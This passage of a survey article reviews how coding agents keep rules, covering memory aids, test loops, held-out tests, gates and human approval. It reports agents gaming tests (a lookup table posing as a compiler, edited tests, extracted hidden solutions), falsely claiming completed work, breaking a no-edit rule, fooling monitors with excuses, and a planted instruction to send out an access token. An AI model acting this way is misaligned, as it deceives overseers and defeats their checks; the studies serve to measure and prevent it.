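To find out which parts of the design mattered, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time, with Sonnet working on τ²-Bench. With the complete design, Sonnet solved 61.2% of tasks in this comparison. Forcing the memory agent to send a reminder at every step gave 61.5%, and taking away its stored notes gave 60.8%. Showing the working agent all the notes, with no reminders, gave 58.6%.

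Wu and colleagues argue for the complete design because it did best when they gave the three types of customer service equal weight. The results over all tasks, though, provide little evidence that staying silent helped, or even that the notes did. A strong model that looked only at the task and the last few messages was almost as useful. The most valuable part may have been a second opinion just before the agent acted.

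A weak memory agent can also make the working agent perform worse. On another set of command-line tasks, the open model Qwen3.5-27B slightly lowered the working agent's scores when it served as the memory agent. After the researchers trained it for that role, it raised the scores.

### A notebook that didn't help

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports a more discouraging result from a simpler design. The researchers ran ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with and without a notebook. The agent doing the task could write a note at any time, and the harness inserted all of the agent's notes into the system prompt on every turn.

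On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, the notebook didn't improve any model's score, which ran from 0 to 1 and gave credit for partly finished work. Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but two of the six lost only 0.03 points, the same as a model they count as unaffected. Four models clearly did worse, losing between 0.06 (Mistral Nemo) and 0.14 (Kimi K2.5).

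They suggest that writing notes used up steps and that the growing notebook took up context space. That is plausible, because each run was limited to 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens, but they didn't test the explanation separately. The harness also gave the model the conversation history at each step, so many notes probably repeated what it could already see.

### Why the designs have different effects

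The notebook and the constraint tracker both add text on every turn, yet only the tracker showed a benefit. The five designs differ mainly in who writes the record, when it enters the context and what the researchers measured.

| Design | Who writes the record | When the model sees it | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, pinning | Harness | After each compaction | Forbidden actions | Down from 30% to 0% |
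| Wang and colleagues, extractor | Small separate model | After compaction | Choices that follow the rule | Up from about 54% to 95% |
| Liu, Qian and colleagues, tracker | Test software | Every turn | Plans that satisfy all constraints | Up by about 5% to 15% |
| Wu and colleagues, memory agent | Strong second model | When that model sends a reminder | Tasks solved | Up by 2 to 8 points |
| Khanal and colleagues, notebook | Working agent | Every turn | Share of the task completed | No gain |

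The first two designs restore information the model has lost. Putting a missing rule of a few dozen tokens back in the context can completely change the model's next action. The notebook mostly added to what was already in the context, and the working agent had to use its own steps to write it.

The outcome measure matters just as much, because success scores are weak evidence of whether agents keep their rules. Khanal and colleagues measured only completed work, so their notebook might have helped agents keep rules without improving their scores. In a single experiment that measured both, the tracker helped models satisfy constraints much more than it helped them solve the tasks.

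For a few important prohibitions, inserting all of them is therefore safer than searching for the relevant ones. Chen found no violations even when the relevant rule was pinned among 15 others. This approach has a limit, because the models in *Prompt Design at Scale* no longer followed their rules reliably when given 80 at once. A project with hundreds of rules has to select among them, and triggers based on the agent's current action seem more suitable than a search based on the user's last message.

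## Test feedback and what passing tests does not show

A test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result. If an agent's code breaks a requirement that a test checks, running the test produces an error message. That message can put the requirement back in the agent's context without the agent having to search for the right note.

### The test loop

A coding agent typically edits the code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again until everything passes or its budget runs out.

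Suppose the invented online shop has to accept discount codes of up to 20 characters. A developer could write this test:

```
def test_long_discount_code():
    code = "WINTERCLEARANCE-2026"    # 20 characters
    order = place_order(discount_code=code)
    assert load_order(order.id).discount_code == code
```

The test places an order with a long discount code, reloads the order and checks that the code is unchanged. Because the test is a file on disk, it still works after ten compactions, even if no summary mentions discount codes. If an agent breaks the feature next month while working on something else, the test will fail and its message will point to the problem.

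This depends on the agent running the test and leaving it intact. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study of outdated instruction files, some agents used an old command that appeared to succeed but ran no tests.

### A passing test and a broken rule

The shop's instruction file also tells agents never to edit anything in `billing/migrations/`, which holds the scripts that set up and change the billing database. An agent adds support for longer discount codes, runs the test above, and gets a database error because the code is too long. It traces the error to an old script in that folder that limits codes to 10 characters. It changes the limit to 20 and reruns the tests, which all pass because they build a new database from the scripts each time.

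The agent has broken the rule, and the feature doesn't work either. The shop's live database ran that script months ago and won't run it again, so its limit is still 10 and customers with longer codes will get an error. An agent that obeyed the rule would have reported that the billing database needed a change and left the change to a person.

Tests work well for checking results, such as what the program returns or stores. They usually can't check rules about how the agent works, such as which files it may edit, which commands it may run or when it must ask permission. Breaking some of these rules leaves traces that a program can check, and a gate could have blocked the edit to the billing folder, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent asked permission first.

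### Visible and held-out tests

Tests can also miss faults in the results themselves. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing results on visible tests, which the agent can run while it works, with results on held-out tests, which it never sees.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs from written specifications. In the researchers' reference versions, the programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables separately from grouping rows, and a held-out test might do both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference versions pass every test.

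The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes all 40 visible tests and 60 of 80 held-out tests has a gap of 25 percentage points between its pass rates (100% − 75%).

The study covered about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that ran several other models. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely.

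The gap grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 to 28 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. They reported a worst-case gap of 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The slope describes the worst runs rather than typical ones, and length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

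Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three of the study's search methods.

These methods determine how an agent uses extra attempts. One repeatedly revises a single version, another also saves the best version so far, and the third, AIDE, branches from whichever version scores highest on the visible tests. None reliably closed the gap, and in several settings it grew as the search continued.

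In one AIDE run, more search made the result worse. The task was to build a C compiler, and at one point the agent had a real one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" just looked up each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE chose it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

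### Whether the gap shows gaming or incomplete work

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure should track. But an agent can produce a gap either by gaming the tests or by doing honest work that is incomplete in ways the visible tests don't reveal. Four programs from the study illustrate the difference.

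| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table in place of a C compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Real C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

Only the lookup table is a clear case of gaming. In the database, the agent had written separate code for each kind of query, so the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. When they classified the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common.

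Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, which has 186,000 lines of code, under human supervision in a separate project. Nobody developed it against SpecBench's visible tests, so it could not have gamed them, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of that came from accepting invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The project's own tests, over 900 programs for checking compilers, didn't cover this. Part of any gap can therefore come from differences in what the two sets of tests cover rather than from how the agent behaved.

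A gap of zero isn't proof of good work either. Some of the agents' compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests.

More visible tests may help an agent that has overlooked something, but an agent that is gaming its tests can also game the new ones. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9. However, the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, probably because those combinations were hard to get right even when the agent could see the tests.

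The model's written reasoning often doesn't show which of the two has happened. *Why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum post that mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, reports that models often misrepresent their work without any sign of planning to. Typical reasoning before a false report is just "Let me summarize what I've done."

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separated gaming from incomplete work by giving agents tests that no honest solution could pass. A model altered the tests for hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench and real problem reports from SWE-bench. In one version of each task, a single expected value was wrong, so that a test might require 3 where the task description implied 2. In the other, two checks contradicted each other.

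Agents had instructions not to modify the tests and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain rather than shape the code to pass it. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions, so Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate.

When one value was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, OpenAI's o3 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected result.

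Stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, which is another sign that the gap there mostly measures incomplete work.

These rates are much higher than in the compaction experiments, where agents rarely broke a rule they could still see. This is probably because obeying the rule here meant finishing with a failed test, and coding agents work towards passing tests.

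On the puzzles, the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. With contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of puzzles under the loosest prompt, which told it to pass all the tests without modifying them. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that contradictory tests can look like a mistake in the assignment, and an agent might repair the mistake and openly report doing so. That would not be dishonest, so the cheating rate may overstate how often models try to deceive. Such a repair would still break an explicit instruction to leave the tests alone.

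### Results for newer models

The models in ImpossibleBench are now more than a year old, and results for newer models are mixed. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on Anthropic's own set of impossible coding tasks. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them without a warning and 20.0% when told not to cheat, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for the older Opus 4.6. Later in the year, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 said the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

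When METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR also estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured in human working time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes METR as saying that it did not consider any of these numbers "a robust measurement".

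Phan and colleagues tested nine more recent agents on ten kinds of work, most of which included a clue leading to an illicit shortcut. Averaged over all ten, the cheating score ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In the software category, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol all scored 0%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 68%. However, that category counts attempts to find an existing fix, not tampering with tests. GPT-6 Sol scored 72% overall despite its 0% in software, so an agent that behaves well in one kind of work may not in another. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it.

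Training is probably one cause. Developers commonly reward a coding model when its code passes a hidden set of tests, which also rewards any shortcut that gets the code to pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly all the recent models it tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems, and argues that they learned this in training. After testing models on cybersecurity tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute similarly said that cheating is "substantially shaped" by training techniques, and not just by raw capability (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

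### How agents exploit test feedback

Tests used for training usually check only the final state of the code, so they don't show how the agent produced it. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team examined the full records of a model's attempts at software tasks and sorted suspicious behaviour into seven kinds. The table shows how common each kind was and how often the attempts containing it passed the tests. About 60% of all attempts passed.

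| What the agent did | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searched the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaped the code around guesses about the grading | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altered the set-up that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looked outside the project for information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
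| Altered the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two kinds that involved actively seeking the answer were associated with a higher pass rate, and the association was far stronger for retrieving a finished solution. The team had already removed some easy shortcuts, which may be why tampering wasn't associated with a higher pass rate. Agents may also tamper mainly when they are stuck, which would lower the pass rate associated with tampering regardless of its effect.

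These figures are counts of suspicious behaviour, which may not be cheating. In the team's example of an agent altering tests, the agent had only added a new test file to reproduce a bug, after noting that it wasn't supposed to modify the existing ones. Searching a project's history can also be ordinary engineering.

The team then trained a model with a monitor that read the whole record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. Averaged over three sets of tasks, 28.57% of attempts passed with a shortcut after ordinary training, compared with 0.56% after training with the monitor. The share that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The monitor also produced these measurements, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what the monitor detects. The team tried to limit this by regularly reviewing new attempts and adding to the monitor's list of patterns.

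### Restricting the tests

Hiding the tests is the most direct way to stop an agent from gaming them. When Zhong and colleagues did this on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, cheating fell to nearly zero. But agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use test results to work out what to fix.

A developer can avoid some of that loss by keeping both kinds of test, as SpecBench does, and using the held-out ones only to accept or reject finished work. Someone then has to write a second set of tests and keep it away from the agent. If the harness reports held-out failures to the agent, the agent can fit its code to those tests too. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit after failures raised their success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

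Hidden tests also don't help if the agent can find the solution elsewhere. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on a multilingual version of SWE-bench and got a pass rate of 91.2% with the standard harness and 82.0% with a stricter one. Cursor says its own model's score with the standard harness on a related benchmark "mixed coding ability with access to known fixes".

When tests are read-only, agents can still use the feedback, and on ordinary tasks they did about as well as with full access. The restriction worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from writing code that recognises a particular test. A person also has to update the tests when the requirements change.

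Another option is to let agents end a task by flagging it for a human, as Zhong and colleagues did. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. The main drawback is that someone has to spend time handling the flagged tasks, which seems worthwhile when the rule matters.

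None of these measures would have enforced the shop's billing rule. A held-out test that used a copy of the live database would have caught the failure with long discount codes, but not a forbidden edit that did no immediate harm.

### Independent evaluators

A second model can check what the tests leave out by reading the record of the agent's actions or by trying out the finished program.

Reading the record of an agent's run is an unreliable way to detect cheating on complex tasks. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 look for cheating in runs that had passed impossible tests. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the agent was supposed to stop using an outdated setting but kept giving it priority because the altered test required it. The agent described this as "backward compatibility", and the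 monitoring model accepted the explanation.

The Qwen team tested evaluators that inspect a finished program. Each evaluator turns the specification into a checklist, checks the program against each item and gives an overall score. For each of 104 long tasks, the team gave the evaluator up to four programs and counted how often the one it scored highest also did best on the project's own tests.

The first evaluators had faults that made their approval unreliable. They often read the code without running it, or tested individual functions and missed that the program didn't start. Some repaired the program before grading it, and others excused failed checks. Rewriting the instructions to address these faults raised the share of correct choices from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a further version with even more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%.

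Accuracy also depended on the model. In a separate comparison using the best instructions, Claude Opus 4.7, the best evaluator, chose correctly 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four programs. Opus's mistakes were usually not large, since its choices scored on average about 5 percentage points below the best program available.

The comparison also treats the project's own tests as correct, so an evaluator's score can fall when it finds a fault that the tests miss. The figures therefore measure how well an evaluator can substitute for tests, but not how well it detects problems the tests don't cover, such as a broken rule about how the work was done.

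## Automatic checks and gates that enforce rules outside the model

Unlike an instruction file, a gate checks each action the model requests, so it can block a forbidden action even when the model has lost or is ignoring the rule against it.

Tests could not have stopped the agent in the online shop from editing the billing folder, but one line of settings could. In Claude Code it would look like this:

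```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(billing/migrations/**)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

The deny rule blocks edits to anything in that folder. The ask rule makes the harness get the user's approval before it runs a command that begins with "git push", which sends code to a shared server. Allow rules let an action run without approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't create an exception to a broad deny rule.

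Developers can also write their own checks as hooks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists OpenClaw, Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI among the products that can run such a check before every tool call.

### Where a check can sit

The shop's instruction file has three rules, and each needs a check at a different point.

To enforce the ban on editing the billing scripts, a check has to run before the edit happens. Anthropic describes a hook that stops Claude Code from deleting a folder. The harness passes the proposed command, `rm -rf /tmp/build`, to a short script, which finds "rm -rf" and returns a denial. The harness then drops the command and shows the model the reason. If the script finds nothing wrong, the command still has to pass the ordinary permission rules.

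The harness can wait until after an edit to check the rule about using `logging` instead of `print`, because the agent can easily correct a violation. It can run a style checker on each edited file and show the agent any violations.

The rule about running the tests is a requirement, so no single action breaks it. A hook that runs when the agent tries to finish can check whether the tests have run since the last edit and, if not, send the agent back to work. The hook Nijkamp and colleagues used to make their agent update its state file ran at the same point.

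### Rules with no matching control

Most security rules that developers write for Claude Code have no built-in control to enforce them. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) used a language model to find 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and judge whether Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce each one. Two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be.

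The harness can enforce "Never run npm publish" because it can recognise that command, but for "Never put customer secrets in logs", something has to decide what counts as a secret. The study did not count hooks, so developers could probably enforce many of the other rules with a little code, such as a scanner that blocks commits containing passwords. The search missed about a third of the security rules in the files that a practitioner read in full, so the percentages apply only to the rules it found.

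Both kinds of rule look the same in the file, and the developer gets no feedback about which kind they have written. Yan therefore calls the file a "write-only channel."

The same problem occurs in the code of agent systems. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined the constraints on their model calls. Where the model's answer affected a decision, 20.5% of constraints existed only in the prompt, compared with 22.1% elsewhere, so the more important calls had hardly any extra protection. In one trading system, the prompt specifies at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

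### Turning a written rule into a check

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that generates checks from an instruction file. One of its examples is a rule from the file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor: "NEVER use `npm run compile` to compile TypeScript files". The project already compiles its code continuously in the background, and its developers want agents to read the output of that process instead. ContextCov handles the rule in six steps:

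1. **Parse the file.** ContextCov splits the file into headings and the items below them, and stores each rule with its headings. This one is under "Validating TypeScript changes". Headings can limit a rule's scope, since "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't apply to the whole project.
2. **Rewrite the rule.** A language model combines the rule with its headings into a statement that makes sense alone, here "Block npm run compile commands".
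3. **Choose a type of check.** A model assigns the rule to one of four types: commands, source code, project structure that a program can verify, or design principles that need judgement. This rule is about a command.
4. **Generate the code.** A coding agent writes a short Python function that takes a command and returns whether it may run. ContextCov makes sure that the function runs and saves it in a file, where developers can edit it or switch it off.
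5. **Intercept the action.** ContextCov puts its own small program in front of the real npm. When the agent calls npm, this program runs first and applies the check.
6. **Return the reason.** A permitted command goes on to the real npm. For a forbidden one, the agent gets an error message that quotes the rule and directs it to the background compiler's output.

Like the message from a failed test, this error puts the rule back in the agent's context when the agent needs it, but the error appears before the forbidden command has run.

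### How well the generated checks worked

Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The tasks are older than instruction files, so Sharma generated them for the 12 projects from their contributor guides and configuration. The agent worked with the file alone, with a second model that reviewed its changes against the file, or with ContextCov's checks. The reviewer and the checks could each send the work back up to five times.

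| Feedback to the agent | Final changes with no violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the file | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Review by a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

With ContextCov, the remaining violations were all in the source code, and none involved commands or project structure.

The 88.3% probably overstates how well the agent followed the rules, because the score came from ContextCov's own checks and the agent had already received feedback from them. Some of the checks were also wrong. Of the 781 generated functions, 780 were valid Python, but when human annotators examined 384 of the violations the functions reported in existing code, only 82.81% were real. The 82.81% doesn't account for violations the checks missed.

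The 50.3% is doubtful for a different reason. Sharma reports that the checks found 151 of the 300 reviewed changes clean, with an average of 1.01 violations per change, and gives the same two figures for the reviewing model's own verdicts. The checks and the model are unlikely to agree so precisely, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. The finding that review was worse than no feedback therefore needs confirmation.

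With ContextCov, the agent solved 13 more tasks than with only the file (p = 0.031) and 15 more than with a reviewer (p = 0.046). Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and neither result would be statistically significant after the usual correction. The results are reasonable evidence that the checks didn't reduce task success overall, but only weak evidence that they improved it. Of the 265 changes with no violation, 109 still failed the task's tests.

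### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the same limits with and without enforcement. Their agents translated a large physics program from Fortran to C++. One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, for up to five cycles. In CodeScribe, the researchers' own harness, a program counted the agent's steps, allowed only listed shell commands and protected certain files. In a version of the loop built with Claude Code, the limits were in the prompt but nothing enforced them.

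In the prompted version, the writing agent often exceeded the step limit stated in its prompt, once reaching 67 steps when the limit was 30. No agent exceeded the limit in CodeScribe, because the program stops an agent when it reaches the limit. Models may be bad at counting their own steps, as they were at counting items within an answer in Zhu and Yuan's conversations. A simple counter in the harness fixes that problem.

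The comparison is small, with eight enforced runs and three prompted ones, and the two harnesses differed in other ways. With Claude Opus 5, each translated file cost $0.95 to $1.07 in CodeScribe, compared with $1.18 and $1.88 in the prompted version. With the cheaper Sonnet 5, CodeScribe cost more, about $2 per file compared with $1.12, although each of those runs finished only three files. Sonnet's commands failed more often in the restricted shell, and every rejected command used up a step. The cost of enforcement seems to depend partly on how well the model recovers from a rejected command.

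Both versions used the same check before accepting a file. A script first altered the translated file and confirmed that the benchmark result changed, which showed that the benchmark used the file. It then ran the unaltered translation and compared the result with the original program's. Another script stopped agents from starting new groups of files while three finished groups were waiting for human approval.

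### A rules file compared with a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file on Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model). Each agent worked on up to 20 small projects. All but Gemini CLI also did tasks with a forbidden shortcut or a trap. In some, a service refused the agent's request, but the documentation mentioned an old route marked "do not use". Others offered a destructive administrative command, or contained planted text telling the agent to send its access token to another address.

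For these three kinds of task, a gate stood between the agent and a simulated service. It compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones, without using a model. Agents made a forbidden request in 5 of 90 gated steps (3 of the 45 without the rules file and 2 of the 45 with it). All five cases involved OpenCode, and the gate blocked every forbidden request.

Dhuri had also planned to run the agents without the gate, both with and without the rules file, but an error in the run script left those runs out. The study therefore can't show whether the file alone would have prevented anything. The only ungated runs used a neutral file with no relevant rules, and in 7 of those 45 a forbidden request reached the service. Each kind of task and file had only 15 runs, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had set in advance as the minimum for a verdict.

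One hint that the file made a difference comes from OpenCode. In all five runs without the file, it used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, no such token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt to use one. Dhuri had switched off the agents' permission prompts, so the results don't show what the prompts would have stopped.

The largest effect was in the ordinary tasks, which had no gate. With the rules file, Codex's average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Two rules had clashed. Agents had to implement exactly what the task asked, but they also had to require an idempotency key for any request that a customer's software might send twice. The key is a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request, so that it doesn't, for example, charge a customer again.

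Codex required the key in parts of the program where the task hadn't mentioned it. The hidden tests didn't send a key, so they failed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

Codex's reading was defensible because the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The loss came from only 6 of 12 small projects, and a clearer rule might have avoided it. To write a gate, someone would still have had to resolve the ambiguity by choosing one reading, and the gate would then have imposed that reading on all four agents, even if it was wrong.

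### Wrongly generated checks

A model that converts rules into checks can make serious mistakes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often this happened when a model turned the written policies in τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks into gates. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past it. Another generated rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even check a flight's status.

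NOMOS had to repair or reject 37% of the generated airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. It found these faults by checking each rule against the tool descriptions, for example to see whether a tool had the field the rule referred to. Other faults appear only in use. One rule from the development phase passed these checks but would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that had completed their tasks correctly. Yu and colleagues found the problem by replaying recorded sessions through the gate, which is a sensible precaution for any new rule.

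With the repaired rules, the gate cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of when the agent needs the customer's confirmation, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8%.

### Blocked legitimate work

People also write faulty gates. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote gates by hand for the same airline tasks. The simulated booking system carries out any properly formed request, even a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Before each change, the gates read the booking record and check whether the policy allows the change.

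Four gates together raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. Gates can raise the success rate here because a task counts as failed if the agent makes a forbidden cancellation. In one task where the customer lies to get a cancellation, the agent succeeded in all 16 runs with gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

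Reddy and colleagues then compared the calls each gate had blocked with the correct solution to the task. They also audited a fifth gate, which they had left out of the main set.

| What the gate checked | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the booking can be cancelled | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Whether the agent has read the record it is changing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
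| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic-economy restrictions (left out of the main set) | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Whether the number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time, but it was part of the set that raised the overall success rate, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have kept it. Even a correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

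A gate can also enforce its rule exactly as written and still stop legitimate work. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues' gate allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance.

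Developers also have to decide what happens in doubtful cases. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Reddy and colleagues made the opposite choice for software faults and let the agent's request go ahead if a gate crashes. Strictness seems right for deleting a user's mail, where a mistake may be permanent, but for a project's choice of tools, frequent wrong blocks could easily do more harm than an occasional violation.

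### Rules that need judgement and actions outside the gate

A gate needs a rule that a program can check using only the request and the available records. VS Code's instruction file also forbids a component from using another component's storage keys just to change the other component's behavior. To apply this rule, a program would have to know which code belongs to which component and what the change is for. ContextCov gives such questions to a language model and uses the answer to warn, not to block. Claude Code's hooks can also consult a model. Using a model allows more rules to be checked, but the model can misjudge them, as did the evaluators that accepted excuses for altered tests.

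Automatic checks can't enforce a decision that nobody has made. The specification for the physics program didn't define how to represent Fortran's number types in C++, so some agents wrote real C++ types and others wrote placeholder integers. Both versions passed every benchmark, and only one run flagged the problem for a person.

A gate also covers only the requests that pass through it and match its rules. Dhuri's gate blocked every forbidden request because Dhuri knew in advance what to put on the list. Anthropic warns that a rule about a shell command matches the text Claude usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program the command runs. It recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach, however the agent words it. Sharma likewise describes ContextCov as protection against a well-meaning agent's mistakes,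 not against an attacker.

Dhuri also advises giving an agent only the access its task needs. Yue's agent was only supposed to suggest which emails to archive or delete, so it could have worked with read-only access to her inbox.

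## Human review and approval

A gate can't determine whether a code branch is one of the "old branches" the user wanted to delete, so harnesses leave many such decisions to a person. The person can step in before an action, during the run, when the agent asks a question, or after the work is finished.

### What the person sees

When an agent requests an action that needs approval, the harness pauses and shows the action, usually a command or an edit, to a person who can allow or deny it. Claude Code required approval for every file write and shell command by default when Anthropic introduced an alternative in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

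To interrupt a run, the person watches the agent's messages and tool calls as they appear and stops or redirects the agent. The harness doesn't wait for the person, who has to notice the problem in time. The stop command also has to work, and Yue's messages to OpenClaw failed to stop it.

Sometimes the agent pauses to ask a question or present a plan. It does this only when it has recognised that there is a choice to make, and the person sees the agent's own description of that choice.

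Someone reviewing finished code usually sees a diff, a list of the lines the agent added and removed. The diff doesn't show which files the agent read, which commands it ran or what data it sent elsewhere.

Many people oversee agents in more than one way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt agents and 52.3% said they check the result at the end.

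### Too many requests and habitual approval

Users approve almost everything Claude Code asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they read plans more closely, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

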